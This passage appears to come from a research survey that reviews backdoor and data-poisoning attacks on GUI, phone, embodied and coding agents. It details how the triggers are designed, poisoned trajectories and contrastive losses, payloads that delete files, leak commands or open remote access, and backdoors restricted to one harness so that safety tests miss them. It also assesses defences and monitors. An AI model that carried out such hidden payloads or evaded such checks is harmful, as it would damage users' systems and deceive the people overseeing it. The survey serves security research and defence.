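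The researchers poisoned 6,551 of about 65,000 grounding examples (10%) from websites and phone apps. They tested the models on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of phone, web and desktop screenshots, and counted an attack as successful if the model's coordinates matched the patch's location.

| Model | Correct element on clean screens, clean model → backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.0% → 71.6% | 94.1% |
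| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.0% → 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.5% → 82.0% | 95.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.6% → 41.4% | 60.1% |

Unpoisoned models hit the patch in at most 3.3% of trials on average. LLaVA-NeXT was probably harder to attack because it is poor at grounding in general, so it has trouble finding a patch just as it often fails to find a button. The three Qwen models followed the patch on at least 96% of desktop screens, although the training data contained no desktop screens. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was still close to 90%.

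Ye and colleagues then built complete agents on the poisoned models. They fine-tuned the end-to-end agents on clean phone and web trajectories with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The 7-billion-parameter agent still targeted the patch in 86 to 91% of phone trials and 97 to 98% of web trials. On clean screens, its step success rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the rate for an agent built on an unpoisoned model.

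How much of the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning depended on which part of the model the researchers had poisoned. A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a language model, which processes them. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the ASR on phone tasks after clean fine-tuning was about 75% when they had poisoned only the vision encoder, and 9 to 17% when they had poisoned only the language model. They say that fine-tuning all of the weights might remove the backdoor, but they did not try it.

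In the modular agents, GPT-4o did the planning and had no backdoor. The agents still clicked on the patch in 82 to 88% of web trials, because the poisoned grounding model chose the coordinates. On desktop tasks, they did so only 39 to 42% of the time. The researchers suspect the rate was lower because the desktop screenshots had a higher resolution, since a vision-language model shrinks large images, which alters the patch.

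An attacker could hide the patch in a product photo, a profile picture or a video thumbnail. Its location determines what the click does. In one of the paper's examples, the patch is on a cookie banner's "Accept All" button, and an agent that was about to search eBay accepts the cookies instead. To put the patch on a consent or payment button, the attacker has to control the page. If the attacker can only upload a photo, a click on it will usually just open the attacker's own listing. Ye and colleagues varied the patch's size, its intensity and the screen resolution, but they didn't test image compression, which many websites apply to uploads and which can distort fine noise.

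### Phone agents that wait for the right situation

*Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentGhost, an attack that needs no altered pixels. The backdoor activates when the user's goal meets one condition and the state of the interaction meets another. The researchers trained three such combinations into the same agent.

| User's goal | State of the interaction | Hidden action |
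|---|---|---|
| Install an app | The agent has already scrolled | Delete the contents of a folder |
| Search for something | A certain screen state, such as a pop-up or loading page | Open the attacker's web address |
| Buy something | The task has passed a certain point | Send details of the device to the attacker |

Of the three triggers, only the screen state is strictly visual. The other two depend on what the agent has done so far. After the hidden action, the agent continues the user's task and can complete it, as in the attacks that leave the final answer correct.

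The researchers call their method episode-level poisoning, where an episode is a complete trajectory. They select episodes whose goal meets the first condition, then replace the recorded action only at steps where the interaction is also in the required state. The other steps keep their normal actions, so the same episode trains the model to behave normally when only the goal condition is met and to return to normal behaviour after a replaced action.

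The poison rate is unclear. Cheng and colleagues write that they altered a random 10% of the steps that meet both conditions. If the other 90% had kept their normal actions, the model would have learned to behave normally in most triggered cases. But the ASR was near 100%, so either the 10% refers to a larger set of steps or the researchers left the remaining matching steps out of the training data. In a separate test, the attack was much weaker at poison rates of 0.1% and 1%, and its ASR exceeded 90% at rates above 5%.

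Simpler attacks disrupted the agent's ordinary work. When the researchers used a fixed sentence in the request as the trigger, the share of ordinary steps with exactly the right action fell from 75.8% to 61.1%. They attribute this to a conflict between learning the backdoor and learning the task, and their "min-max" training objective is meant to reduce it. The objective adds a contrastive loss, which sorts the model's internal representations by class. Here the classes are clean samples and the three kinds of triggered sample. If $v_i$ is the representation of sample $i$, $P(i)$ the set of other samples in its class and $k$ a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them, the loss has the form

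$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_p / k)}{\sum_{q \neq i} \exp(v_i \cdot v_q / k)}.$$

It falls when samples of one class have similar representations and samples of different classes do not. The whole objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The name refers to minimising errors in the output while maximising the distance between classes, although mathematically the training minimises a single sum.

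The contrastive loss mainly protects ordinary performance. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, the ASR was already 99.9%, and the agent chose exactly the right action on 74.4% of ordinary steps. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the figures were 99.8% and 78.9%. The paper gives $\lambda = 1$ as its main setting, but this would remove the SFT loss from the formula, so the formula and the setting cannot both be right.

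The main experiments used OS-Atlas-Base-7B, an open-weight model for operating graphical interfaces, and two phone benchmarks. AndroidControl has one version with an instruction for each step and another with only the overall goal. A triggered step counts as a successful attack if the agent outputs the exact malicious action.

| Benchmark | ASR | Exact action on ordinary steps, clean → backdoored |
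|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, with step instructions | 100% | 75.8% → 76.4% |
| AndroidControl, goal only | 99.8% | 61.0% → 59.3% |
| AITZ | 99.7% | 72.5% → 72.3% |

The paper's summary puts the loss in ordinary performance at only 1%, which understates the loss for the goal-only version. In that version, the agent's accuracy in choosing an action type fell from 86.0% to 82.9%, and its exact accuracy on scrolling fell from 78.7% to 62.9%. A developer who examined each action type separately might notice these drops. The main results also omit the false-trigger rate (FTR) when only one of the two conditions holds, which would be the most informative test of a combined trigger.

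### Notifications as triggers

AgentGhost activates when the user happens to create the right situation, so the attacker cannot choose the moment. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker that control by using the app icon in a phone notification as the trigger. An attacker who knows the victim's phone number or account name can send an ordinary message or friend request, and the phone displays the notification over whatever the agent is doing. This is easier than altering pixels, because the attacker doesn't have to control a website or app or guess which page the agent will visit.

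Each icon triggers one action. In the experiment with three triggers, one icon makes the agent declare the task complete, another sends it to the home screen and a third makes it tap a fixed point. A series of messages from different apps could in principle produce a sequence of actions.

The icons are hard to learn because they are tiny and all notifications have nearly the same frame. A model trained in the usual way tends to react to the frame and mix up the icons. Luo and colleagues therefore train in two phases. In the first, they use only triggered screenshots and a contrastive loss like the one above, with one class per icon. In the second, they fine-tune on triggered screenshots, clean screenshots and screenshots with harmless notifications. The harmless notifications teach the model not to react to the frame alone.

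The researchers started from 5,000 clean samples and generated 5,000 poisoned ones for each of three triggers, or three poisoned samples for every clean one. A smaller test with 2,000 poisoned samples per trigger reached an attack success rate above 91%. Both victim agents, SeeClick and OdysseyAgent, derive from Qwen-VL-Chat, and the researchers trained separate versions of OdysseyAgent for different divisions of its dataset.

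| Agent | ASR, three triggers | ASR, up to nine triggers | FTR, up to nine triggers | Correct actions, clean → up to nine triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 95.6% | 99.6% | 11.0% | 62.1% → 58.2% |
| OdysseyAgent, App | 95.9% | 92.2% | 18.6% | 57.2% → 55.8% |
| OdysseyAgent, Task | 91.9% | 85.1% | 25.4% | 56.0% → 50.3% |
| OdysseyAgent, Random | 90.2% | 89.3% | 12.2% | 74.9% → 70.0% |

For SeeClick with three triggers, the paper's text gives 92.5% instead of 95.6%. Skipping the first phase lowered OdysseyAgent's ASR by 8 to 16 points. But when the first phase only partly separated the icons, ASR was lower (74 to 78%) than without that phase (82%), probably because the phase damaged the model's existing skills before the separation was good enough to help.

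Between one in nine and one in four harmless notifications would set off an attack action, a false-trigger rate (FTR) that Luo and colleagues describe as low. The real rate of unwanted activations would be higher, because the triggers are the icons of popular apps such as WeChat and Instagram. A friend's message sets off the backdoor just as the attacker's does, and the FTR does not count this as an error. An attacker could avoid some of these accidents by choosing the icon of a rarely used app, but fewer victims would have it installed.

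The attacker also cannot see the victim's screen. A tap at a fixed point may hit a payment button or an empty area, so a precise sequence of actions would be hard to steer remotely. Making the agent declare its task complete works regardless of what is on the screen. Luo and colleagues argue that a notification stays visible for 2 to 5 seconds and that agents take a screenshot every 2 to 3 seconds, so the agent would usually see it. However, they tested only recorded screenshots, so their experiments don't show that the timing or a whole sequence of notifications would work.

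Realistic notices can also trigger attacks that slow an agent down. In *SlowBA*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write extremely long reasoning when a website's permission request or a system update notice appears. The agent still usually chooses the right action, but so slowly that it might miss a deadline.

### A household object seen from any angle

A robot moving through a kitchen may see a knife from above, from the side or half hidden behind a bowl, whereas a notification appears upright in a fixed part of the screen. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained backdoors that respond to such objects in simulated homes. When a knife comes into view in the simulator OmniGibson, the agent abandons its task, picks up the knife and puts it on the sofa. In ALFRED, another set of household tasks, the agent picks up a vase and drops it on the floor. Successful attacks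 took nine steps on average.

The researchers produced the poisoned trajectories by letting an ordinary model work on a household task until the object appeared. A fixed program then took over and carried out the malicious plan, and only this later part went into the poisoned data. For OmniGibson, they collected 1,533 malicious steps from 156 trajectories and 1,606 benign steps from 71. They varied the amount of malicious data, which made up 23% to 50% of the SFT data in the main experiments on open-weight models.

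SFT on this mixture taught InternVL3-8B to carry out the malicious plan but did not reliably teach it to wait for the trigger. The model started the plan in half of the trigger-free OmniGibson scenarios and 81% of those in ALFRED.

Zhan and colleagues solved this with contrastive trigger learning. For each moment at which the object first appears, they replay the same actions in the same scene without the object. This yields two images, $v_+$ with the object and $v_-$ without it, that share one history $h$. The model then learns to prefer the malicious action for $v_+$ and the benign action for $v_-$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model after SFT. The change in an action's log-probability since then is

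$$g(a) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, v) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h, v).$$

If $a^w$ is the preferred action, $|a^w|$ its length in tokens and $a^l$ the other action, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(a^w) - g(a^l)\,]\big) - \frac{\alpha}{|a^w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(a^w \mid h, v).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the model for favouring the preferred action more strongly than it did before. The second keeps that action probable in absolute terms. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each effect. Within a pair, the history and the rest of the scene are the same, so the model can fit both preferences only by basing its choice on the object. Boisvert and colleagues' browsing experiments isolate the trigger in a similar way, using clean copies of triggered pages, but without an explicit preference.

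| Model and simulator | ASR, SFT only → with contrastive training | FTR, SFT only → with contrastive training | Task success: trained on benign data / SFT only / with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniGibson | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7.0% → 0% | 17% / 10% / 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ALFRED | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% | 32% / 17% / 34% |
| InternVL3-8B, OmniGibson | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 0% | 19% / 11% / 23% |
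| InternVL3-8B, ALFRED | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% | 24% / 16% / 26% |

The ASR counts only completed malicious plans, so it is stricter than the single-action rates for phones. In OmniGibson, many attacks failed because the agent navigated badly or couldn't grasp the knife after detecting it. The fully trained agents seem slightly better at ordinary tasks than those trained on benign data, but the difference is one to four tasks out of 100 and may be due to chance. Each FTR of zero also comes from 100 scenarios, so the true rate could still be about 3%.

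Contrastive training cannot replace SFT. When the researchers skipped SFT, Qwen2-VL-7B recognised the knife almost perfectly but completed only 3 to 4% of its ordinary tasks.

The backdoor also responded to partly visible vases, and to knives in unlikely places such as bathrooms and gardens. The OmniGibson simulator draws boxes around task-related objects, including the knife, which made recognition easier. In ALFRED, which had no such boxes, the attack success rate was lower for Qwen2-VL-7B but higher for InternVL3-8B.

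### What the attacker has to control

| Attack | Before deployment | When the agent is in use |
|---|---|---|
| VisualTrap | Some of the grounding data | An image on the screen, in the right place |
| AgentGhost | Training data and the loss | Nothing, because the user and the task create the trigger |
| AgentRAE | Training data and both training phases | A message to the victim through the right app |
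| BEAT | Training data and both training stages | An object in the agent's view, unless one is already there |

Only VisualTrap is purely a data-poisoning attack. An outsider could add its examples to a public dataset, and a developer who trained on them using ordinary methods would create the backdoor. The other three attacks assume an attacker who trains the model and publishes it or offers it as a service.

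The tests without the special training show how well these attacks would work with poisoned data alone. AgentGhost would be almost as effective, since its ASR was 99.9% with ordinary SFT. The notification backdoor would still work 76 to 86% of the time in OdysseyAgent, but it needs thousands of poisoned samples, which an outsider would struggle to get into a dataset. The household backdoor would be weakened most, because its many false activations would quickly expose it.

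Zhan and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not support preference training with images. At first, the model failed to learn the trigger, even with equal numbers of malicious and benign steps in the training data. After further training on data with many trigger moments, the ASR reached 32% in OmniGibson and 56% in ALFRED, with FTRs of 10% and 20% respectively.

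### Defences against visual triggers

Most of the defences that the researchers tried either clean the user's request or train the model further.

| Attack | Defence | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VisualTrap, language model poisoned | Further training on clean grounding data | 80% → 40% |
| VisualTrap, vision encoder poisoned | The same, with more data | Little change |
| AgentGhost | Removing unusual words from the request | 100% → 87.6% |
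| | Translating the request into German and back | 100% → 99.7% |
| | Fine-tuning on clean data | 100% → 80.6% |
| | Removing some neurons, then fine-tuning | 100% → 92.3% |
| | Training the model to prefer correct actions over random wrong ones | 100% → 22.1% |
| AgentRAE | Fine-tuning on clean data | 90.2% → 86.4% |
| | Removing some neurons, then fine-tuning | 90.2% → 88.9% |
| | Distillation from a fine-tuned copy | 90.2% → 89.2% |
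| BEAT | A warning against harmful actions in the system prompt | 77.9% → 64.7% |
| | Fine-tuning on benign data | 77.9% → 0% |

Two of these results look better than they are. After the preference training against AgentGhost, the agent still chose the malicious type of action in 87.5% of triggered cases, usually with the wrong details. Wrong details don't necessarily make the action less harmful, for example if the agent deletes a different folder. The content of the safety warning against BEAT may not have caused the drop in ASR. When Zhan and colleagues reworded the original system prompt without changing its meaning, the ASR fell to 65.9%, almost as far as with the warning.

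Fine-tuning removed BEAT's household backdoor but barely affected the notification backdoor, possibly because of where each is stored. BEAT kept the vision encoder fixed during SFT, so its backdoor had to form in the language model. Further training of the language model also weakened VisualTrap. But the studies used different models and amounts of clean data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

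Luo and colleagues also consider hiding the notification area from the agent, but object that some tasks depend on notifications. A user could still silence notifications during other tasks, which would block the attacker's messages without changing the model.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, take a different approach and check each action before the agent carries it out. On a normal screen, the instruction determines where the agent clicks, so a different instruction should lead to a different click. If a noise patch controls the click, changing the instruction makes little difference. The check works as follows:

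1. It compares the model's internal state with its states on known clean screens. About 95% of clean steps look ordinary and pass without further tests.
2. For the rest, it replaces the instruction with up to four requests to click other visible elements and measures how far the internal state moves.
3. It blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time, and measures the movement again.
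4. It raises an alarm if a region has unusually strong influence or the instruction unusually weak influence.

Let $u$ be the excess influence of the strongest region and $v$ the shortfall in the influence of the instruction, both relative to equally unusual clean screens. The alarm condition is

$$\sqrt{\max(u,0)^2 + \max(v,0)^2} > \text{threshold}.$$

Because negative values count as zero, a normal result on one measure cannot cancel a suspicious result on the other.

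Kou and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each with 10% poisoned steps. In one, which resembles VisualTrap, the agent clicks a patch placed at a random position. The check caught 96.2% of the steps on which this backdoor fired. The best-known simple alternative, which only looks for unusual internal states, caught 53.2% at the same target false-alarm rate, because the model's internal states when it clicks a patch are much like those for any other click. Against a faint image spread over the whole screen, the full check caught 89.8%, about the same as the simple one. On a 7-billion-parameter model that was not used to design the check, it caught 88.3% of steps with the patch backdoor.

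The check makes a clean step take about 10% longer and needs the model's weights and about 400 clean steps for calibration. It wrongly flagged 0.6 to 0.8% of clean steps. If these errors were independent, the check would stop about one in ten clean 15-step tasks for human review. With a stricter false-flag target of 0.5%, detection of the patch backdoor fell to 70.2%.

The check is designed for triggers on the screen and would probably miss most AgentGhost triggers. Part of each AgentGhost trigger is the user's goal, so replacing the instruction removes that part, and the agent responds to the new instruction as it would on a clean step. If the other part is an earlier scroll or the number of steps taken, it isn't in the screenshot, so blurring the screen would not reveal it.

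## Backdoored coding agents

A coding agent lists, reads and edits files and runs terminal commands, so anyone who can make it run one command of their choice can take over the machine. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues trained a backdoor that lets an attacker do this into Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both are open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. The attack is named after a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, according to the historian Doukas, the defenders left open in 1453.

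The user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as find leftover to-do comments in a project, and one of the project's files contains the trigger. When the agent reads that file, the model writes an extra tool call. The harness executes it alongside the search, and the final reply mentions only the search results.

The agents in the 2024 experiments wrote their actions as plain text, which a program built for each agent interpreted. Current harnesses instead give the model a list of tools, each with a schema that specifies which arguments the tool accepts. The harness executes any call whose arguments fit the schema, including a malicious one. Many harnesses also offer similar tools, so a backdoor trained for one harness may work in another.

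### What the attacker controls

The attacker fine-tunes a model, publishes the weights with an attractive claim about its coding ability and waits for people to download it. They choose all the training data, the training method, the trigger and the payload. Someone who slips recordings into another company's dataset could not poison a quarter of the data or add a second training stage, so the results below cannot show what a few planted samples would do. In the Microsoft blog post *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of both poisoned datasets and poisoned models, but Syros and colleagues test only an attacker who publishes the finished model.

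The attacker needs to know how a harness presents its tools and their results. Anyone can find this out, even for a proprietary harness, by connecting it to a local model and recording what it sends. The trigger also has to reach the agent, for example in a file name or a line of a file. Syros and colleagues exclude users who approve each command by hand, so their success rates apply to agents that act without asking for approval.

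An attacker with this much control may not need poisoned trajectories. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that implants a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the method edits fewer than ten neurons and that frontier AI agents can find such edits.

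### Payloads that end the task and payloads that run beside it

Syros and colleagues tested three payloads.

| Payload | Type | What happens to the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files in the working directory | Truncating | It ends, because its files are gone |
| Install a hook that sends the attacker every command typed later | Interleaving | The agent completes it |
| Open a connection through which the attacker can control the machine | Interleaving | The agent completes it |

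The poisoned trajectories differ accordingly. For a truncating payload, the trajectory stops soon after the trigger (as before, $u_t$ is the agent's reasoning and action, and a hat marks the attacker's changes):

$$(x,\; o_1, u_1, \dots, \hat o_i, \hat u_i,\; \hat o_{i+1}, \hat u_{i+1}).$$

The trigger is in $\hat o_i$ and the payload is in $\hat u_i$. In the last turn, $\hat u_{i+1}$, the model notes that the payload has run and ends the task. Without this turn, the model would learn to make the malicious call but not to stop afterwards, and might repeat the call endlessly.

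For an interleaving payload, the original ending stays in place:

$$(x,\; o_1, u_1, \dots, \hat o_i, \hat u_i,\; \hat o_{i+1}, \hat u_{i+1},\; o_{i+2}, u_{i+2}, \dots, u_N).$$

Here $\hat u_i$ contains the malicious call alongside the ordinary ones, and the agent then finishes its work. In both cases, the training loss covers only the turns from $\hat u_i$ onwards, and the earlier turns serve only as context. The model therefore mainly learns the link between trigger and payload from a poisoned trajectory.

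### Clean counterfactuals and the true share of poison

A model trained on such data could learn the wrong cue. If the trigger often appears in directory listings, for example, the model might run the payload after any directory listing. Syros and colleagues therefore pair each poisoned trajectory with a counterfactual, a copy of the original clean trajectory. The copy has the same history and tool result but no trigger, and the agent continues with its normal next steps. The pairs work like the household scenes with and without a knife. Syros and colleagues did not train a model without counterfactuals, so their experiments do not show how many false triggers the pairing prevents.

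The counterfactuals also make the poison rate misleading. Syros and colleagues define the rate $\rho$ relative to the original clean trajectories alone. With $k$ counterfactuals for each poisoned trajectory, the share of poison in the whole training mixture is

$$p = \frac{\rho}{1 + (1+k)\rho}.$$

At a stated rate of 50% with one counterfactual each, this gives $0.5 / (1 + 2 \times 0.5) = 25\%$. The paper's clean data consists of about 2,400 trajectories, which leads to these approximate numbers:

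| Stated poison rate | Poisoned trajectories | Counterfactuals | Share of the whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 240 | 8.3% |
| 25% | 600 | 600 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 25% |

A larger Qwen3.5 model, with 122 billion parameters, produced the clean trajectories in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The researchers kept only correct solutions. The tasks come from the dataset that *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced for training terminal agents.

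### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar repositories

Syros and colleagues tested the backdoors on held-out tasks from the training dataset and on five open-source repositories not used in training. In the repositories, they gave the agent simple requests, such as listing the test files or summarising the project, and placed the trigger in a file name or a file's contents. They ran each request 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the payload achieved its intended effect, counting only runs in which the agent saw the trigger. The table shows results at stated poison rates of 25% and 50%.

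| Model and payload | ASR on familiar tasks, 25% → 50% | ASR in unfamiliar repositories, 25% → 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, delete files | 95.3% → 95.3% | 63.4% → 84.4% |
| 4B, leak commands | 92.2% → 85.9% | 32.7% → 94.8% |
| 4B, remote control | 85.9% → 93.7% | 44.3% → 89.7% |
| 9B, delete files | 100% → 100% | 49.2% → 94.0% |
| 9B, leak commands | 95.3% → 93.8% | 58.4% → 84.1% |
| 9B, remote control | 96.9% → 95.3% | 57.9% → 89.0% |

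The two poison rates looked equally effective on familiar tasks, but in unfamiliar repositories, doubling the stated rate increased the attack success rate by 21 to 62 percentage points. The researchers tried stated rates of 10% or less only with the command-leaking payload. At those rates, the attack sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never in an unfamiliar repository. The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to attack.

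Results differed widely between repositories, so the averages depend heavily on which five were tested. At the 25% rate, the 4B model ran the payload in 90 to 95% of runs when it had to search for comments and act on them. When asked to report a package's version and purpose, it never ran the payload, whichever one the researchers had trained.

The unfamiliar tasks are also easy. Most need only a few files, and the agent had at most 30 turns and ten minutes, so the test shows that the backdoor works in new repositories but not that it works late in a long task there. The figures are also somewhat higher because they count only runs in which the agent saw the trigger. In the 4B model's best result, the researchers planted the trigger in 100 runs, and the agent saw it in 90 and carried out the attack in 85. The success rate among those 90 runs, averaged by repository, is 94.8%.

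False triggers were rare. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared in the 100 runs without the trigger, which is compatible with an actual false-trigger rate (FTR) of up to about 3%. The exception was the 9B model with the remote-control payload at the 50% poison rate. It tried to open the connection in 5 of 20 runs in which the user had only asked it to list and explain the files in a clean repository.

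### Reasoning about the trigger

In the poisoned trajectories, the agent explicitly notes the trigger in its reasoning before the malicious call and confirms afterwards that the payload has run. Syros and colleagues removed these remarks from the training data and repeated the attack with the command-leaking payload at the 50% rate.

| Poisoned samples | 4B, familiar | 4B, unfamiliar | 9B, familiar | 9B, unfamiliar |
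|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning about the trigger | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Without it | 1.6% | 1.0% | 60.9% | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that the remarks split a hard association into two easy ones. The probability of a turn is the probability of its reasoning $r$ multiplied by the probability of its action $a$ given that reasoning:

$$\pi_\theta(r, a \mid h) = \pi_\theta(r \mid h)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid r, h).$$

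With the remarks, the trigger only has to change the model's next thought, and a thought about running the payload makes the payload almost certain to follow. Without them, a short keyword earlier in the context has to outweigh several sentences the model has just written about the user's task, all of which point to an ordinary call. The 9B model managed this on familiar tasks, perhaps with help from other regularities in the training data that unfamiliar repositories lack. The researchers did not test this mechanism, which they could have done by deleting the remark while a backdoored agent was running and checking whether the payload still followed.

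In a different setting, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* similarly found that documents stating the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose generally produced a much stronger backdoor than sample conversations demonstrating it. In both studies, putting the rule into words helped the model apply it in new situations.

Syros and colleagues also present the results without the remarks as a comparison with *BadAgent*. This may be unfair to *BadAgent*, because the poisoned shell trajectory that Wang and colleagues printed in 2024 mentions the trigger in its reasoning. The comparison shows that Syros and colleagues' attack needs the remarks, but it provides little evidence of how the original *BadAgent* data would perform on a newer model.

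This finding could help defenders, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can stop a malicious call if the model first writes that it has noticed a trigger. People who run an open-weight model themselves can see all of its reasoning, so they could set up such a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues more generally that models often state their misbehaviour in their reasoning, so monitors that read it may catch more than monitors that see only actions. The monitor has to stop the call before the harness executes it, because reading the log afterwards would not restore deleted files.

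The opportunity to detect backdoors from a model's reasoning may not last, because the attacker writes the reasoning in the poisoned samples. Syros and colleagues did not test whether a remark that sounds like routine maintenance would work as well as an open mention of a trigger. They cite Severi and colleagues, who trained a model in stages until it produced an attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked harmless. Suspicious reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor, but its absence does little to rule one out.

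### Restoring performance with reinforcement learning

The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which would discourage people from using them. Syros and colleagues therefore added a short stage of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 clean tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt. If $r_g$ is the score of attempt $g$ and $G$ the number of attempts, the training signal is

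$$\hat A_g = r_g - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i.$$

Training makes the steps of an above-average attempt more likely and those of a below-average attempt less likely. The clean tasks don't contain the trigger, so the model rarely runs the payload and loses points for it, which probably explains why the backdoor survived. The table shows the average scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack success rate (ASR) of the command-leaking payload in unfamiliar repositories.

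| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

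The claim in the paper's summary that the backdoored models "can outperform the clean baseline" holds on these averages for only one model on one benchmark. The 9B model barely recovered and stayed 7 points below the original on SWE-bench Verified. Syros and colleagues describe the recovery as nearly complete because they also calculate scores without the runs that exceeded the time limit. On that measure, the 9B model scores 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3% for the original. But leaving out those runs hides how much fine-tuning slowed the models, which users would notice. The 9B model's timeouts on SWE-bench doubled from 46 to 92.

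The comparison also lacks a model that went through the same two stages with clean data. Ivison and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5 on existing clean datasets could lower its scores by as much as 10 points, so the 5 to 7 points lost here may have little to do with the poison. They also trained the original models with much longer reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning them first. On TerminalBench-Lite, this raised the 4B model from 33.6% to 54.3% and the 9B model from 49.4% to 65.6%, although with a different harness. An honest publisher could therefore offer a much better model than the backdoored one. A user who compares the backdoored 4B model only with the original would still see an improvement on one benchmark.

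### From Claude Code to Pi and Codex

The researchers had built the poisoned trajectories in Claude Code's format. To test whether the backdoor depended on that format, they ran the models trained at the 50% rate in two other harnesses, the open-source Pi and OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

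Claude Code and Pi both have a tool that takes a shell command directly. Codex takes the command in a different form, so the model has to write the payload in a form that didn't appear in the poisoned data. The researchers think this probably explains the lower success rate. When the model made the malicious call in another harness, it reproduced the payload almost perfectly, and it never made the call without the trigger.

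These averages, too, hide large differences between repositories. In Pi, the 4B model carried out the attack in at least 85% of runs in four repositories and in none of the runs in the fifth. In Codex, neither model carried it out in that fifth repository. The results for Claude Code also differ from the earlier 94.8% and 84.1%, and the paper doesn't explain why. In one repository, the 9B model's success rate was 37% in the main test of the command-leaking payload and 65% in this one, so differences of a few points between harnesses would mean little.

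An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. Syros and colleagues trained a version that should activate only if the trigger appears and the harness offers a particular tool exclusive to Claude Code. The counterfactuals include samples with only the trigger and samples with only the tool. With both present, the ASR was 62.8% for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. It fell to zero for both models when the researchers removed the tool from Claude Code or ran the models in Pi. The 9B model was slightly less selective and ran the payload in 1 to 5% of runs without the trigger.

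A security team that tests a downloaded model in its own simplified harness could therefore give it the exact trigger and see nothing unusual. The team would have to test the model in the harness its users run, with the same list of tools.

### Why coding agents needed more poison than the shop agent

In the shopping experiment, 100 poisoned trajectories (2.5%) were enough for an attack success rate of 97%. In the coding experiments, the attack never worked in an unfamiliar repository with about 240 poisoned trajectories, and worked roughly half the time with about 600. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect these results.

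| | Shop agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | New tasks in the same shop | Simple requests in unfamiliar repositories |
| Training tasks | Customer conversations | Terminal tasks, often about 30 turns long |
| Model | Qwen2.5, without long reasoning | Qwen3.5, with long reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | All weights | A small set of added weights (LoRA) |
| Trigger | A paragraph of privacy boilerplate | A short invented keyword |

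The test tasks explain part of the difference, because the coding backdoors did much better on familiar tasks at the same poison rates. They probably don't explain all of it, because the shop backdoor also worked in 82% of triggered trials on airline tasks that its training data did not cover, with a poison rate of 5%.

The coding attack failed on short requests in unfamiliar repositories, so long test tasks cannot be the reason. Task length could still have made the attack harder during training, because a short keyword is easy to miss in a long recording. Ivison and colleagues measured an average of 31.5 turns on a sample of their tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash.

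The models' long reasoning is a more likely explanation, since the attack nearly vanished when the reasoning in the poisoned samples didn't mention the trigger. The shop trajectories didn't need to mention it. The fine-tuning method may also contribute. In the *BadAgent* experiments, it mattered more than the amount of poisoned data.

A tool-use study made a direct comparison for only one item in the table, the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues found in their browsing experiments that random-looking identifiers were much harder to learn as triggers than ordinary prose. An invented keyword in a file name resembles the identifiers more than the prose.

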